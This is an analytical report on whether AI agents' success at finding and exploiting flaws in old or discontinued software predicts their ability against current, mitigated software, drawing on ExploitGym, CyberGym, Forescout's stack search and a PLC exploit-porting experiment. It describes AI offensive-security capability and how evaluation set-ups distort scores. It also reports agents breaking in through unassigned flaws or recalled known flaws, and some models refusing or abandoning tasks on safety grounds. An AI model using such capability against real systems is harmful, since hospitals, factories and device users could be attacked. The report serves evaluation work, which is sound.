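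The studies also cover different periods. Clark and colleagues followed each release only until its fourth vulnerability. Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD for years, starting when its code was no longer new. The project had begun in 1996 as a copy of an older system, NetBSD, and its developers had already audited the code thoroughly, so any honeymoon for much of it had probably ended.

### Why a frozen release is different

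Old code in a maintained project gets safer because developers fix its flaws and include each fix in the next version. A copy of an old release gets no fixes once support ends. Its flaws remain, while attackers continue to learn about its code, partly by studying newer versions that share it.

If the 87 flaws found in OpenBSD's original code were 68% of the total, version 2.3 started with about 129. The developers had fixed those 87 by the end of 2005, which left about 42 in the current version. An unpatched copy of version 2.3 would still have had all 129, about three times as many, and 87 of them were public knowledge.

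The current version also has flaws that the old one never had, because developers keep adding code. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 reported vulnerabilities entered the code after version 2.3. A project that adds a lot of careless code could become less secure than its old release. The falling densities that Shi and colleagues measured suggest this didn't happen in OpenBSD or Firefox, but it may happen elsewhere.

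Most retired software, including end-of-life products and superseded versions, no longer changes, so testers should generally expect it to have more flaws per line than its maintained successors. Deprecated components are somewhere in between because they may still get fixes.

### What density does to a test score

Suppose a tester asks an AI agent to search 200,000 lines of code and report every vulnerability it finds. The number it finds should be about:

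flaws found = thousands of lines × density × share of flaws the agent can find

Suppose an AI agent can find 30% of the flaws in any software it tests. An old release with 200,000 lines of code and 0.5 flaws per thousand lines contains 100 flaws, so the agent finds 30. Current software of the same size with 0.05 flaws per thousand lines contains 10 flaws, so the agent finds 3. The number of flaws it finds falls by 90%, although its skill is unchanged.

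The flaws in current software are also probably harder to find, since people tend to find and fix the easy ones first. If the agent can find only 10% of the remaining flaws, its score drops to 1.

| Target | Flaws per thousand lines | Flaws present | Share found | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | 0.5 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Current software, flaws equally hard to find | 0.05 | 10 | 30% | 3 |
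| Current software, flaws harder to find | 0.05 | 10 | 10% | 1 |

The number of flaws an agent finds depends on both its skill and how many flaws the software contains. If an agent finds 30 flaws, a tester can't tell from that count alone whether it found 30% of 100 or 10% of 300. Low counts are also unreliable. If a program has 10 flaws and the agent has a 10% chance of finding each, the agent will find none about a third of the time, and a tester could easily conclude that it can't hack current software.

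Dividing the number of flaws the agent finds by the target's vulnerability density would solve this, but nobody knows the true density. The known density is usually too low, by an amount that depends on how hard people have looked for flaws. A tester who relied on it would underestimate how many flaws the target contains and so overestimate the share that the agent found. The error could be especially large for a discontinued product that few people ever examined.

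Retired software is useful for comparing agents because its flaws stay the same from one test to the next, unlike those of a maintained program. If one agent finds 30 flaws in a retired release and another finds 10, the first is probably better at finding flaws in that release, but the tester still can't tell how many either would find in current software.

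## How far do modern defences lower an AI system's success?

An agent may find the same flaw in an old program and a new one but exploit it only in the old one, because new software usually has more mitigations. The most direct evidence on how much this matters comes from ExploitGym, the benchmark in which agents try to turn a known vulnerability into an exploit. Wang and colleagues ran seven AI models with the targets' mitigations off, then repeated the successful attacks with the mitigations on. The mitigations stopped 71% of the strongest model's exploits and every exploit by the four weakest models.

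### What mitigations do, and which ones old software lacks

Memory-layout randomisation changes where a program's code and data sit in memory each time it runs, as in the photo viewer example. Stack protection places a secret value beside data that an attacker may want to overwrite, and the program stops if that value has changed. Sandboxing confines part of a program so an attacker who takes over that part can't reach the rest.

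Many retired targets lack at least one of these defences. Researchers described stack protection in 1998 and memory-layout randomisation in 2001, so software from the mid-1990s has neither. Later products may also lack them if their makers didn't adopt them. Even browsers have gained important mitigations recently. For example, Chrome's V8 engine has a sandbox around the memory that holds a web page's objects, which has been on by default only since 2024.

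Testers can't always add the defences that old software lacks. ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 past V8 flaws, keeps the usual mitigations only where the old version of V8 supports them, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### How ExploitGym works

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, contains 898 real vulnerabilities that developers had already patched. They come from three kinds of software, and testers can switch different mitigations on or off for each.

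| Kind of target | Vulnerabilities | Mitigations that testers can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs, such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL | 520, from 161 projects | Memory-layout randomisation, stack protection |
| V8 browser engine | 185 | Memory-layout randomisation, V8's memory sandbox |
| Linux kernel | 193 | Memory-layout randomisation, limits on which parts of the kernel an ordinary program can reach |

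For each vulnerability, the agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept, but not normally the patch. It has one attempt of up to two hours to build an exploit that runs its own code with privileges it shouldn't have. It proves its success by reading a secret string, as in a capture-the-flag challenge.

The string proves that the agent broke in, but the agent may have used a flaw other than the assigned one. An AI judge therefore reads the record of each break-in and decides whether the agent used the assigned flaw. Only break-ins that used it count as successes.

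Two of the researchers labelled 59 break-ins by hand to check the judges, but couldn't decide about one. On the other 58, a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched their labels every time, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them 56 times. For most models, both judges scored every break-in and people settled the disagreements. The two judges gave the same verdict in 294 of 313 cases.

The exceptions were Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, whose runs only the Claude judge scored. That judge made two mistakes, both among the 28 cases where the agent had used a flaw other than the assigned one, and each time it credited the assigned flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's successes would be wrongly credited, too few to affect the comparisons below much.

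### Results with the mitigations off and on

Wang and colleagues first gave each agent all 898 tasks with the mitigations off. They then turned the mitigations on and re-ran only the tasks that the agent had solved. The surviving share in the table is the fraction of those tasks that the agent solved again.

| Model | Successes, mitigations off | Successes, mitigations on | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
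| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The top three models rank in the same order with the mitigations on or off, but a test without mitigations would have understated how far apart they are. Mythos Preview had about three times as many successes as GPT-5.4 with the mitigations off and fifteen times as many with them on.

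A tester therefore can't convert one score into the other with a fixed percentage. If GPT-5.4 had kept 29% of its 54 successes, as Mythos Preview did of its own, it would have kept about 15, but it kept 3. The opposite mistake is more worrying. A tester who had measured only GPT-5.4 and applied its 5.6% to Mythos Preview would have expected about 9 successes, but Mythos Preview had 45. Evaluators are in roughly this position whenever they use experience with older models to interpret a new one's results, and the percentage can change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept three times the share that GPT-5.4 did, and the versions tested were dated only seven weeks apart.

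The four weaker models had only 38 successes between them to start with, so their zeros are limited evidence. If each success had the same 5.6% chance of surviving as GPT-5.4's, there would be about a one-in-nine chance that none of the 38 survived. The four models may therefore be no worse than GPT-5.4 at dealing with mitigations. They are almost certainly worse than Mythos Preview, since at its rate about 11 of the 38 would have survived.

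### Differences between kinds of target

The totals combine three kinds of software on which the models did quite differently. Each cell below shows the number of successes with the mitigations off, then on, and in brackets the second number as a share of the first.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 browser engine | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 (23%) | 38 → 17 (45%) | 12 → 3 (25%) |
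| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 (14%) | 27 → 3 (11%) | 22 → 8 (36%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 (5%) | 15 → 0 (0%) | 1 → 1 (100%) |

Mythos Preview's higher surviving share comes mostly from V8. Outside V8, the two models were close, with Mythos Preview keeping 24% of its successes and GPT-5.5 keeping 19%. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview both with and without mitigations. The kernel numbers are small, though, so one more success would have raised Mythos Preview's surviving share there by eight percentage points.

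An overall score can therefore be a poor guide to a model's success against a particular kind of target. Which of the two models is more dangerous depends on whether the target is a browser or an operating system.

I don't think V8 was harder for the best models to exploit than ordinary programs, at least in this set-up. Mythos Preview exploited 21% of the flaws in each group with mitigations off, and GPT-5.5 exploited 14% of those in ordinary programs and 15% of those in V8. Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, which fits the raw counts of successful exploits, but the benchmark has only about a third as many flaws in V8 as in ordinary programs.

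The kernel does seem harder to exploit. Mythos Preview exploited only 6% of the kernel flaws with the mitigations off. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to how differently the kernel can behave from one version or configuration to the next, which forces an attacker to tailor the exploit to each build. If they are right, success against an old kernel may predict success against a new one less well than the shared code would suggest.

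Within V8, agents did better on flaws that people had reported than on flaws that Google's automated testing had found. This is probably because people tend to report more serious flaws, while automated testing also finds crashes that are of little use to an attacker. The same agent could therefore score quite differently on two sets of old V8 flaws, even with identical mitigations.

### How much of the drop is due to mitigations?

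ExploitGym tests the same flaw in the same version of a program with mitigations off and on, so the age of the code can't explain the drop in success, and the experiment doesn't measure the effect of age. The flaws come from past versions of projects that people still maintain, and the V8 flaws all date from when its sandbox was already on by default. A discontinued product may differ from current software in many ways besides its mitigations, including how many unfixed flaws it has.

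The experiment also doesn't show which mitigation reduced the AI's success, because Wang and colleagues published results only for the standard mitigations together. The shares of successes that survived those mitigations are therefore hard to apply to an old product that has, say, memory-layout randomisation but no sandbox.

Re-running only the solved tasks probably makes mitigations look more effective than they are, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on a second try even if nothing has changed. If Mythos Preview could repeat 80% of its successes with the mitigations still off, it would have solved about 126 tasks on a second run, and its 45 successes with mitigations on would be 36% of that, not 29%. Wang and colleagues report no second run with the mitigations off, so the size of this effect is unknown. The agents might also have solved a few previously failed tasks with mitigations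 on, but the counts leave those out.

The two-hour limit may matter even more. In a separate run with a six-hour limit and the mitigations off, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Exploits that must get past mitigations presumably take longer to build, so a short limit would lower scores more when mitigations are on.

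OpenAI's expert-led browser test of GPT-6 Astra suggests the same thing. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's mitigations. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public version, and it did so in another 12 hours. The extra mitigations delayed the attack but didn't prevent it. A two-hour test would have ended in failure with or without them.

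Other features of ExploitGym make its targets easier than real ones. The V8 tasks run the engine without the further sandbox that a browser puts around the whole process, so Mythos Preview's 17 surviving V8 exploits would not by themselves take over a computer through Chrome. Agents can also reset the target and try again until time runs out. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that real attackers may get only one attempt. The benchmark doesn't cover Windows, iOS or Android.

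Some low scores may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of ability. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited, which may be why Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, even though the researchers had arranged for its developer's filters to be off. The models that stopped early were sometimes right, because some of the 898 flaws can't be exploited, though nobody knows how many. Mythos Preview's success rate of 157 out of 898 therefore understates how well it did on the exploitable ones.

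The models also may not have had equal help. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, which ran those tests, say that all the models had identical prompts. I doubt that such a file accounts for much of the difference between 45 successes and 3, but it could have affected the closer comparison with GPT-5.5.

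### Breaking in through a different flaw

Agents often broke into the target without using the flaw they were assigned. With the mitigations off, the seven models broke in 575 times, and 206 of those break-ins (36%) used another flaw.

| Model | All break-ins | Through the assigned flaw | Through another flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
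| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Usually, the agent was studying the assigned flaw when it noticed a more useful one nearby. Less often, it decided the assigned flaw wouldn't work and searched the rest of the program. Wang and colleagues consider finding another flaw an important ability, which seems right to me, since a real attacker doesn't care which flaw works. But they did not count these break-ins as successes. A program may contain other flaws much easier to exploit, and an agent may already know about flaws in an old version from its training data.

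Mythos Preview is 31% ahead of GPT-5.5 if only break-ins through the assigned flaw count, but 8% ahead if all break-ins count.

This matters a lot for tests on retired software, which often has many known flaws. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of exploiting the assigned flaw and a 5% chance of breaking in through each of the program's other flaws. It would get into a current version with 2 other flaws about 28% of the time, and into an old release with 20 other flaws about 71% of the time. The score rises although the agent's skill is unchanged, as with counts of flaws found.

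In one task when OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, the model failed to build a working exploit from the assigned flaw, which dated from 2023. It then recalled a different, publicly known V8 flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI gives this as an example of the contamination it was worried about.

An AI system can score higher on the same old target when mitigations are off or when break-ins through any flaw count. Mythos Preview broke in 226 times with mitigations off and any flaw allowed, and 45 times with mitigations on and only the assigned flaw counted. Under the same change, GPT-5.5 fell from 210 to 21 and GPT-5.4 from 65 to 3. These drops somewhat overstate the effect of the mitigations, because the lower figures exclude any break-ins through other flaws. Even so, how a tester sets up and scores an old target can affect the result more than the choice between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

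### What newer models can do

Models have improved a great deal since May 2026, but later ExploitGym scores don't show how well mitigations work against the newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic now use a revised version of the benchmark with 869 vulnerabilities. Astra exploited 42.4% of them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 does better than Mythos 5. Neither company has published separate results for these models with the targets' mitigations on and off, so the May figures for the share of exploits that still work with mitigations on can't be updated directly.

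Comparing the new scores with the old ones is also risky. GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of 898 flaws, or 13.4%, in the original study, but OpenAI later gave its score as 25.95%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. The score nearly doubled, presumably because the set-up changed. When OpenAI tested Astra, for example, it limited how much text the model could produce but set no time limit, while Anthropic uses limits of two and six hours and has each model judge its own exploits.

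Two other tests give a better idea of recent progress. One uses flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, an already superseded version, without the browser's process sandbox and some other mitigations. Anthropic runs the other, ExploitBench, with V8's sandbox, memory-layout randomisation and stack protection all on. The table shows how many runs ended in a full exploit, combining results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September.

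| Model | Firefox 147, some mitigations missing (250 runs) | ExploitBench, mitigations on (410 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 (9%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 131 (52%) | 99 (24%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 (88%) | 132 (32%) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 (98%) | 222 (54%) |

The tests use different programs and flaws, so mitigations are only one possible reason for the gap between the columns. But the models rank in the same order in both columns, as the top three did in ExploitGym. The Firefox test is also now so easy that it no longer distinguishes the best models well. Mythos 5.1 produced only 11% more exploits than Mythos 5 on that test, but 68% more on ExploitBench. A weakly defended target can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, and later hide how much its successor has improved.

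The rise from 2 exploits to 222 also suggests that standard mitigations are becoming less of an obstacle, at least for known flaws in V8. In the results Cheng and colleagues published in May, Mythos Preview fully exploited 21 of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Only one other model on the leaderboard fully exploited any, and it exploited two using a proprietary set of tools.

Results on the best-defended software are less clear. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, could find vulnerabilities and build pieces of exploits but couldn't carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Astra then did so in OpenAI's expert-led tests, and its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

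The security company Irregular also tested Astra, on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for Sol, but none in the top category, Elite. According to OpenAI, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's results and Irregular's may both be right. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents and work for more than a day. It has also withheld the names and detailed configurations of its targets, so outsiders can't tell whether they were as well defended as Irregular's.

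## What have AI systems found in discontinued products?

There are fewer results from AI systems on discontinued products than on maintained ones. The main one comes from the security company Forescout, which reported in November 2026 that its AI system had helped find 66 previously unknown vulnerabilities in network software, some of which runs on devices that their makers no longer patch. The flaws in ExploitGym come from maintained projects, as do the decades-old flaws that AI systems found in OpenSSL, EDK II and EPICS. People have been hacking discontinued products for longer than AI systems have, and their experience helps in judging the AI results.

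### The Junkyard contest

DistrictCon, a hacker conference in Washington, DC, held its first Junkyard contest in February 2025. Contestants break into products that their makers no longer support and, where practical, demonstrate the attack live on stage. According to the rules for the second edition, the purpose is to find flaws in these products and report them to the makers. Contestants must normally notify the maker at least 60 days before the conference, even though a patch may never follow. Prizes are expected to range from $100 to $5,000.

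A product qualifies even if its support ended only one day before the deadline. The contest therefore treats a program that was supported until last week the same as a router abandoned fifteen years ago, though the program is probably much harder to break into. Products may contain parts that are still supported, but attacks mustn't focus on these because the organisers "are not looking for exploits in current systems".

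Trail of Bits' *Exploiting zero days in abandoned hardware* describes how, in the first contest, the security company's team took complete control of two discontinued devices, a Netgear home router and a Bitdefender box meant to protect home networks. The team developed three separate attacks on the router. All the attacks started from the device's local network, so they don't show that a stranger could have broken in over the internet. The team was runner-up for the most innovative exploitation technique.

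It's hard to tell from this how secure discontinued devices are on average, because the team picked its own targets. It wanted devices cheap enough to buy several of and likely, it seemed, to have interesting flaws "without needing months of reverse engineering". The contest also shows only successful attacks on stage. However, Trail of Bits calls the Junkyard more approachable than Pwn2Own, a better-known contest in which people attack current products, which fits with old products being easier targets. An AI system that breaks into an old router may therefore have done nothing that good human hackers couldn't do fairly quickly.

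Discontinued hardware can be difficult to test, too. Bitdefender's update servers were offline, so the team had to look elsewhere for the box's software, and it thinks it found the latest version. Second-hand devices may also arrive with different versions installed, so testers who try two AI systems on two second-hand routers may unknowingly give them different targets.

### Forescout's search of ten network stacks

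A TCP/IP stack is the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Several manufacturers may build the same stack into their products, so one flaw can affect devices from many companies.

Forescout and its partners had already searched such stacks without AI in an investigation called Project Memoria. The *Project Memoria lookback report* counts 97 vulnerabilities in 14 stacks. The researchers analysed one other stack, lwIP, and found no vulnerabilities. In the 2026 study, Forescout used AI to search ten stacks, seven of which it had examined before.

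The system combined Anthropic's Claude models with existing security tools (Pogorelec, *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices*, 2026). Code scanners first flagged suspicious patterns using 32 rules that the researchers had created, helped by records from earlier investigations. AI agents then judged whether an attacker could reach the suspect code and exploit it. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and researchers could step in to guide it.

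| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Initial findings | 362 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 312 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 99 |
| Confirmed and previously unknown | 66 |

About a third of the 312 candidates were confirmed as vulnerabilities. Some of the rest may be real flaws that nobody managed to trigger, but counting every candidate as a find would have overstated the system's success about threefold. Of the 66 new flaws, 52% are rated high or critical in severity.

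Running the models cost about $1,200 to $2,300, made up of $935 for the automated inspection of the code and an estimated amount for tests that ran the software. *AI cuts networking flaw hunting to 90 hours* (Sugue, 2026) gives an average of $2.58 per finding, but this divides only the $935 by all 362 initial findings. Dividing the full model cost by the 66 new flaws gives $18 to $35 each, still without people's pay. If a researcher earning $100 an hour had worked all 80 hours that Forescout spent on validation, that would have added $8,000, several times what the models cost.

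### Was the AI system really that much faster?

Forescout compares about 90 hours of work with AI (10 of automated analysis and 80 of validation) to about nine months without it. According to Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026), the nine months are the researchers' estimate of how long the same work would have taken, but Pogorelec says they are the time people spent analysing code by hand during Project Memoria.

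Nine months of full-time work by one person is about 1,500 hours, or 17 times 90 hours. If those months covered all 14 of Project Memoria's stacks, ten stacks would have taken about 1,070 hours, and the ratio falls to 12. The ratio is higher if several people worked on the code at once.

The 90 hours also don't include the time Forescout spent building the system, including writing the rules, setting up ways to run the software and refining the agents' instructions. Some of the rules depended on what people had learned in the earlier investigations, which gave the AI system an advantage the first researchers didn't have. Forescout's head of research, Daniel dos Santos, said AI had "dramatically compressed the work" but that it still needed experts.

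I think the speed-up is real, but much less certain than comparing 90 hours with nine months makes it sound. The AI system also missed most of the flaws that people had already found, so it didn't do quite the same job.

### What the rediscovered flaws reveal

The system rediscovered 40% of the previously known vulnerabilities in the ten stacks. This is probably the study's most useful number for judging tests on old software, because it gives a rough way to estimate what share of all the flaws the system found.

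Of the 99 confirmed vulnerabilities, 33 weren't new. If these are the 40% of known flaws that the system rediscovered, the ten stacks had about 82 known flaws, and the system missed about 49 of them. If it was equally good at finding unknown flaws, its 99 finds are 40% of all the flaws in the stacks, which makes the total about 250. People and the AI system have together found about 150, so about 100 remain undiscovered.

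The real total is probably higher. Forescout based its rules partly on earlier findings, and the Claude models' training data may have included descriptions of the known flaws, because Forescout had published results from Project Memoria years before. Both would make known flaws easier to find than unknown ones, so the system's 99 finds are probably less than 40% of the total. But Forescout deliberately limited its budget, and the same models might have found more with more time.

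Even so, stacks that specialists had already searched seem to contain plenty of undiscovered flaws, as OpenSSL did before Heartbleed.

Claroty, another security company, ran a smaller rediscovery test in October 2026. Its researchers had found three vulnerabilities in Danfoss refrigeration controllers earlier in the year, and they wanted to know how quickly and cheaply an AI agent could reproduce them. The title of Zaltzman (2026), *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes*, gives the time. "Firmware" is the device's built-in software, and "root" is full control of the device. These controllers are a poor example of retired software because people clearly still depend on such equipment. Attackers targeted Danfoss refrigeration systems in French supermarkets that same week. Spending half an hour on one product whose flaws people had already found is also a much easier test than searching ten stacks.

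### Old software inside current products

Forescout's totals combine discontinued software with software in products that companies still support, so they don't give a success rate for discontinued software alone. Siemens has identified affected controllers in three of its building automation product lines, and other companies were still investigating in mid-November. Some other affected devices no longer have a maker to patch them.

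It can be hard to say whether a stack is retired. Its developer may have abandoned it while a device maker still sells products that contain it, or the developer may still maintain it after the device maker has stopped issuing updates. As Sugue describes, a fix often has to pass from the stack's developer to the makers of the firmware and the finished product before it reaches users. If any of these companies has stopped supporting its part, the fix may never arrive.

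A tester who attacks a stack that looks obsolete may therefore be attacking equipment in a working hospital or factory. As with deprecated components, this makes the result more informative but also more dangerous. Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to vendors and maintainers. Sugue does not explain why the other 12 were left out, but for some there may have been nobody left to receive a report.

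Tests on open-source software may also make discontinued products look easier to hack than they are. Makers often keep their source code secret, so a tester has only the compiled program that runs on the device. Forescout's system could also analyse compiled programs, but doing so cost about six times as much and took twice as long as analysing source code. An AI system with a fixed budget could therefore do much worse on an abandoned commercial product than on an equally flawed open-source one.

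### Adapting an exploit to a related device

In September 2026, Forescout published an experiment testing whether AI could help people adapt an existing exploit to a related device. Its researchers used Claude to port an exploit between WAGO programmable logic controllers, which are small computers that run industrial machinery. The exploit used a vulnerability with a CVE number from 2021.

Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, describes using AI to port an exploit from one controller model to another. But Cybersecurity Dive describes two devices of the same model, which would make the experiment less informative. Kovacs is probably right, because the other press coverage also mentions more than one model.

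The researchers got the adapted exploit to crash the second controller and run their own code on it. This took hours and more than $500 in model use, and TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* reports that the researchers had to contribute heavily. The process also permanently disabled the device.

TechRadar concludes that the cost and effort make such attacks impractical for criminals. The cost seems to me a weak obstacle, since $500 is very little compared with what an attack on a factory could be worth. The need for expert help is a much stronger obstacle, but it may not last. In its own report, quoted in ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*, Forescout predicts that the cost and expertise needed to adapt exploits across related devices "could fall substantially" as models improve.

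This experiment is indirectly relevant to retired targets. Even if an AI system can hack only the old device, an expert might be able to adapt its exploit to a newer device with AI help. The exploit would then be useful to an attacker even though the system's test score did not predict its ability to hack newer devices.

One success is weak evidence, and both controllers had the same vulnerability, which a newer device may not have. Even if a newer device does have it, the amount of human guidance in the WAGO experiment suggests that exploits for industrial controllers may need tailoring to each device, just as Linux kernel exploits need tailoring to each kernel version.

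The ruined controller also shows why testers may need spare devices. Trail of Bits advises contestants to buy spares in case they break a device by accident. Spare home routers are cheap, but the price of industrial equipment could limit how many attempts a tester can give an AI system, which would make a low score harder to interpret.

### The missing comparison with current software

None of these results comes from running the same AI system, with the same effort, on both a discontinued product and its current counterpart. Forescout's 66 new flaws could therefore reflect a very capable system or very weak software. If the system had also searched ten well-maintained current stacks of similar size, finding 60 new flaws there would suggest that its results on old software are a good guide to its results on new software, while finding only 5 would suggest that they are a poor one.

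The comparison with Project Memoria can't settle this, because the AI and the people examined largely the same software. ExploitGym can't either, because it changes the mitigations but not the software.

Many discontinued products are impossible to compare closely with current software. Some have no successor, and others have one that shares little of their code or whose source code is secret. Superseded versions of open-source projects are much easier to compare, because the latest release is usually public.

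## Do scores on old vulnerabilities predict finds in current software?

Scores on old vulnerabilities predict fairly well which models will find more flaws in current software, but they are a poor guide to how many flaws a model will find or whether it can break into well-defended systems. Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects, because researchers can test a model on an old release and then let it search the latest one. Few models have gone through both steps, so these conclusions are tentative.

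### What a score might predict

To measure predictive validity properly, researchers would give many models the same test on old software, have each search the same current software with equal effort, and check how closely the two sets of results agree. Nobody has published a study like this with more than a few models.

The answer also depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose model A reproduces 60% of a set of old flaws and model B reproduces 30%. If the tester only wants to know which model is stronger, the ranking has to carry over to current software, but the percentages don't have to.

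The tester may instead want to know how many flaws A will find in a current browser. That requires a way to convert A's score on old vulnerabilities into a number of finds, and the conversion depends on how many flaws the browser has and how hard they are to find.

Or the tester may want to know whether A has crossed a danger threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, which requires working zero-day exploits in many hardened systems. Knowing that A is stronger than B doesn't answer that question, because both could be above the threshold or both below it.

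### Which model is stronger?

CyberGym provides the most direct evidence on ranking. Wang and colleagues built it from 1,507 vulnerabilities that became public between January 2017 and April 2025 in 188 open-source projects. In the main task, an agent gets a program's source code from just before the patch and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and must write a proof of concept. The median program has about 387,000 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines.

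Eleven models attempted the task. With extended reasoning switched off where possible, Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 17.9%. GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning, but 22.0% with high reasoning on a random subset of 300 tasks.

Wang and colleagues then gave two of the models the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, with no descriptions, and told them to look for any flaw they could trigger. People checked the resulting crashes.

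| Model | Old flaws reproduced | Crashes in current software | Zero-days confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.4% | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.0% | 56 | 22 |

GPT-5 reproduced 2.3 times as large a share of the old flaws as the other model and found 3.1 times as many zero-days. The two models found four of the same zero-days. GPT-5 found 18 of the 21 that only one model found, so its lead on current software is unlikely to be luck.

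Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities". Two models are weak evidence for this, since a test with no predictive value would still rank them correctly half the time. The result also depends on the settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.1, so a tester who ran GPT-5 only that way would have ranked the two models wrongly.

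*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared more models. Each of its 60 fixed tasks specifies a spot deep inside a real program, and the agent must write an input that makes the program reach that spot in a particular way. The tasks don't use old vulnerabilities. In one version of the test, the agent can check how close each attempt came, while in the other it gets no feedback.

Five models also spent 12 hours on each of 11 real programs, looking for unexplored code and bugs. They started from inputs that 72 hours of automated testing had produced, so most of the easy discoveries had already been made.

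| Model | Fixed tasks solved, with feedback | Fixed tasks solved, no feedback | Confirmed bugs in open search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 55.0% | 50.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 26.7% | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 8.3% | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 8.3% | 2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0 |

The scores with feedback put the models in the same order as the bug counts, apart from one tie. If the two were unrelated, they would agree this well only about one time in 60. The scores without feedback predict less well, placing Qwen3.7-Max third although it found no bugs. This makes sense because agents searching for flaws can normally run the program and see what happens.

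The bug counts are small, and the open search used a preview version of Qwen3.8-Max. Some of the bugs may not be vulnerabilities, because the agents also looked for ordinary malfunctions. Still, SWE-Test and CyberGym are both evidence that a model that does clearly better on fixed tasks in real code will probably also find more new flaws.

Comparisons between agents with close scores are less reliable, because the same agent can do quite differently from one attempt to the next. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 15 real web applications containing 110 listed flaws. In the hardest version, each agent got only the application's address. On the reported single attempt, GLM-5.1 found 11.8% of the flaws and Qwen3.7-Max found 10.9%. Over three attempts, however, Qwen3.7-Max averaged 12.4% and GLM-5.1 averaged 8.2%. Even GPT-5.5, the steadiest of the six,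 found 14 of its 31 flaws only once in three attempts.

The ranking can also change with the skill tested. On the web applications, GPT-5.5 averaged 16.1% and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 14.5%. When Liu and colleagues tested how far the agents could spread through simulated company networks, GPT-5.5 scored 31.7% and Opus 4.7 scored 15.0%, not counting 12 attempts that Opus 4.7 abandoned on safety grounds. Three models tuned to fix ordinary software bugs did well on a test of that skill but reproduced no more than 2% of CyberGym's flaws.

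A ranking of AI models on old vulnerabilities is most likely to hold on another task when the two tasks require similar skills. Reproducing a crash in an old C program is fairly similar to finding a new crash in a current one, but much less similar to breaking into a company.

### How many flaws will it find?

GPT-5's 22 zero-days work out to about one for every 20 projects. Nobody could have predicted that from its 22% score on old flaws.

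Agents in CyberGym's main task are given a description of the vulnerability. Without it, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.4% to 3.5%. Current software comes with no such description, so the lower figure is closer to real discovery. But it probably understates discovery, because an agent gets no credit for finding a real flaw other than the one the testers had in mind. In the SWE-Test paper, Shi and colleagues criticise CyberGym for this.

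Another reason is that nobody knows how many flaws the 431 projects contained. Anthropic's later total of 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects suggests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had found only a small fraction of them, although that total comes from newer models.

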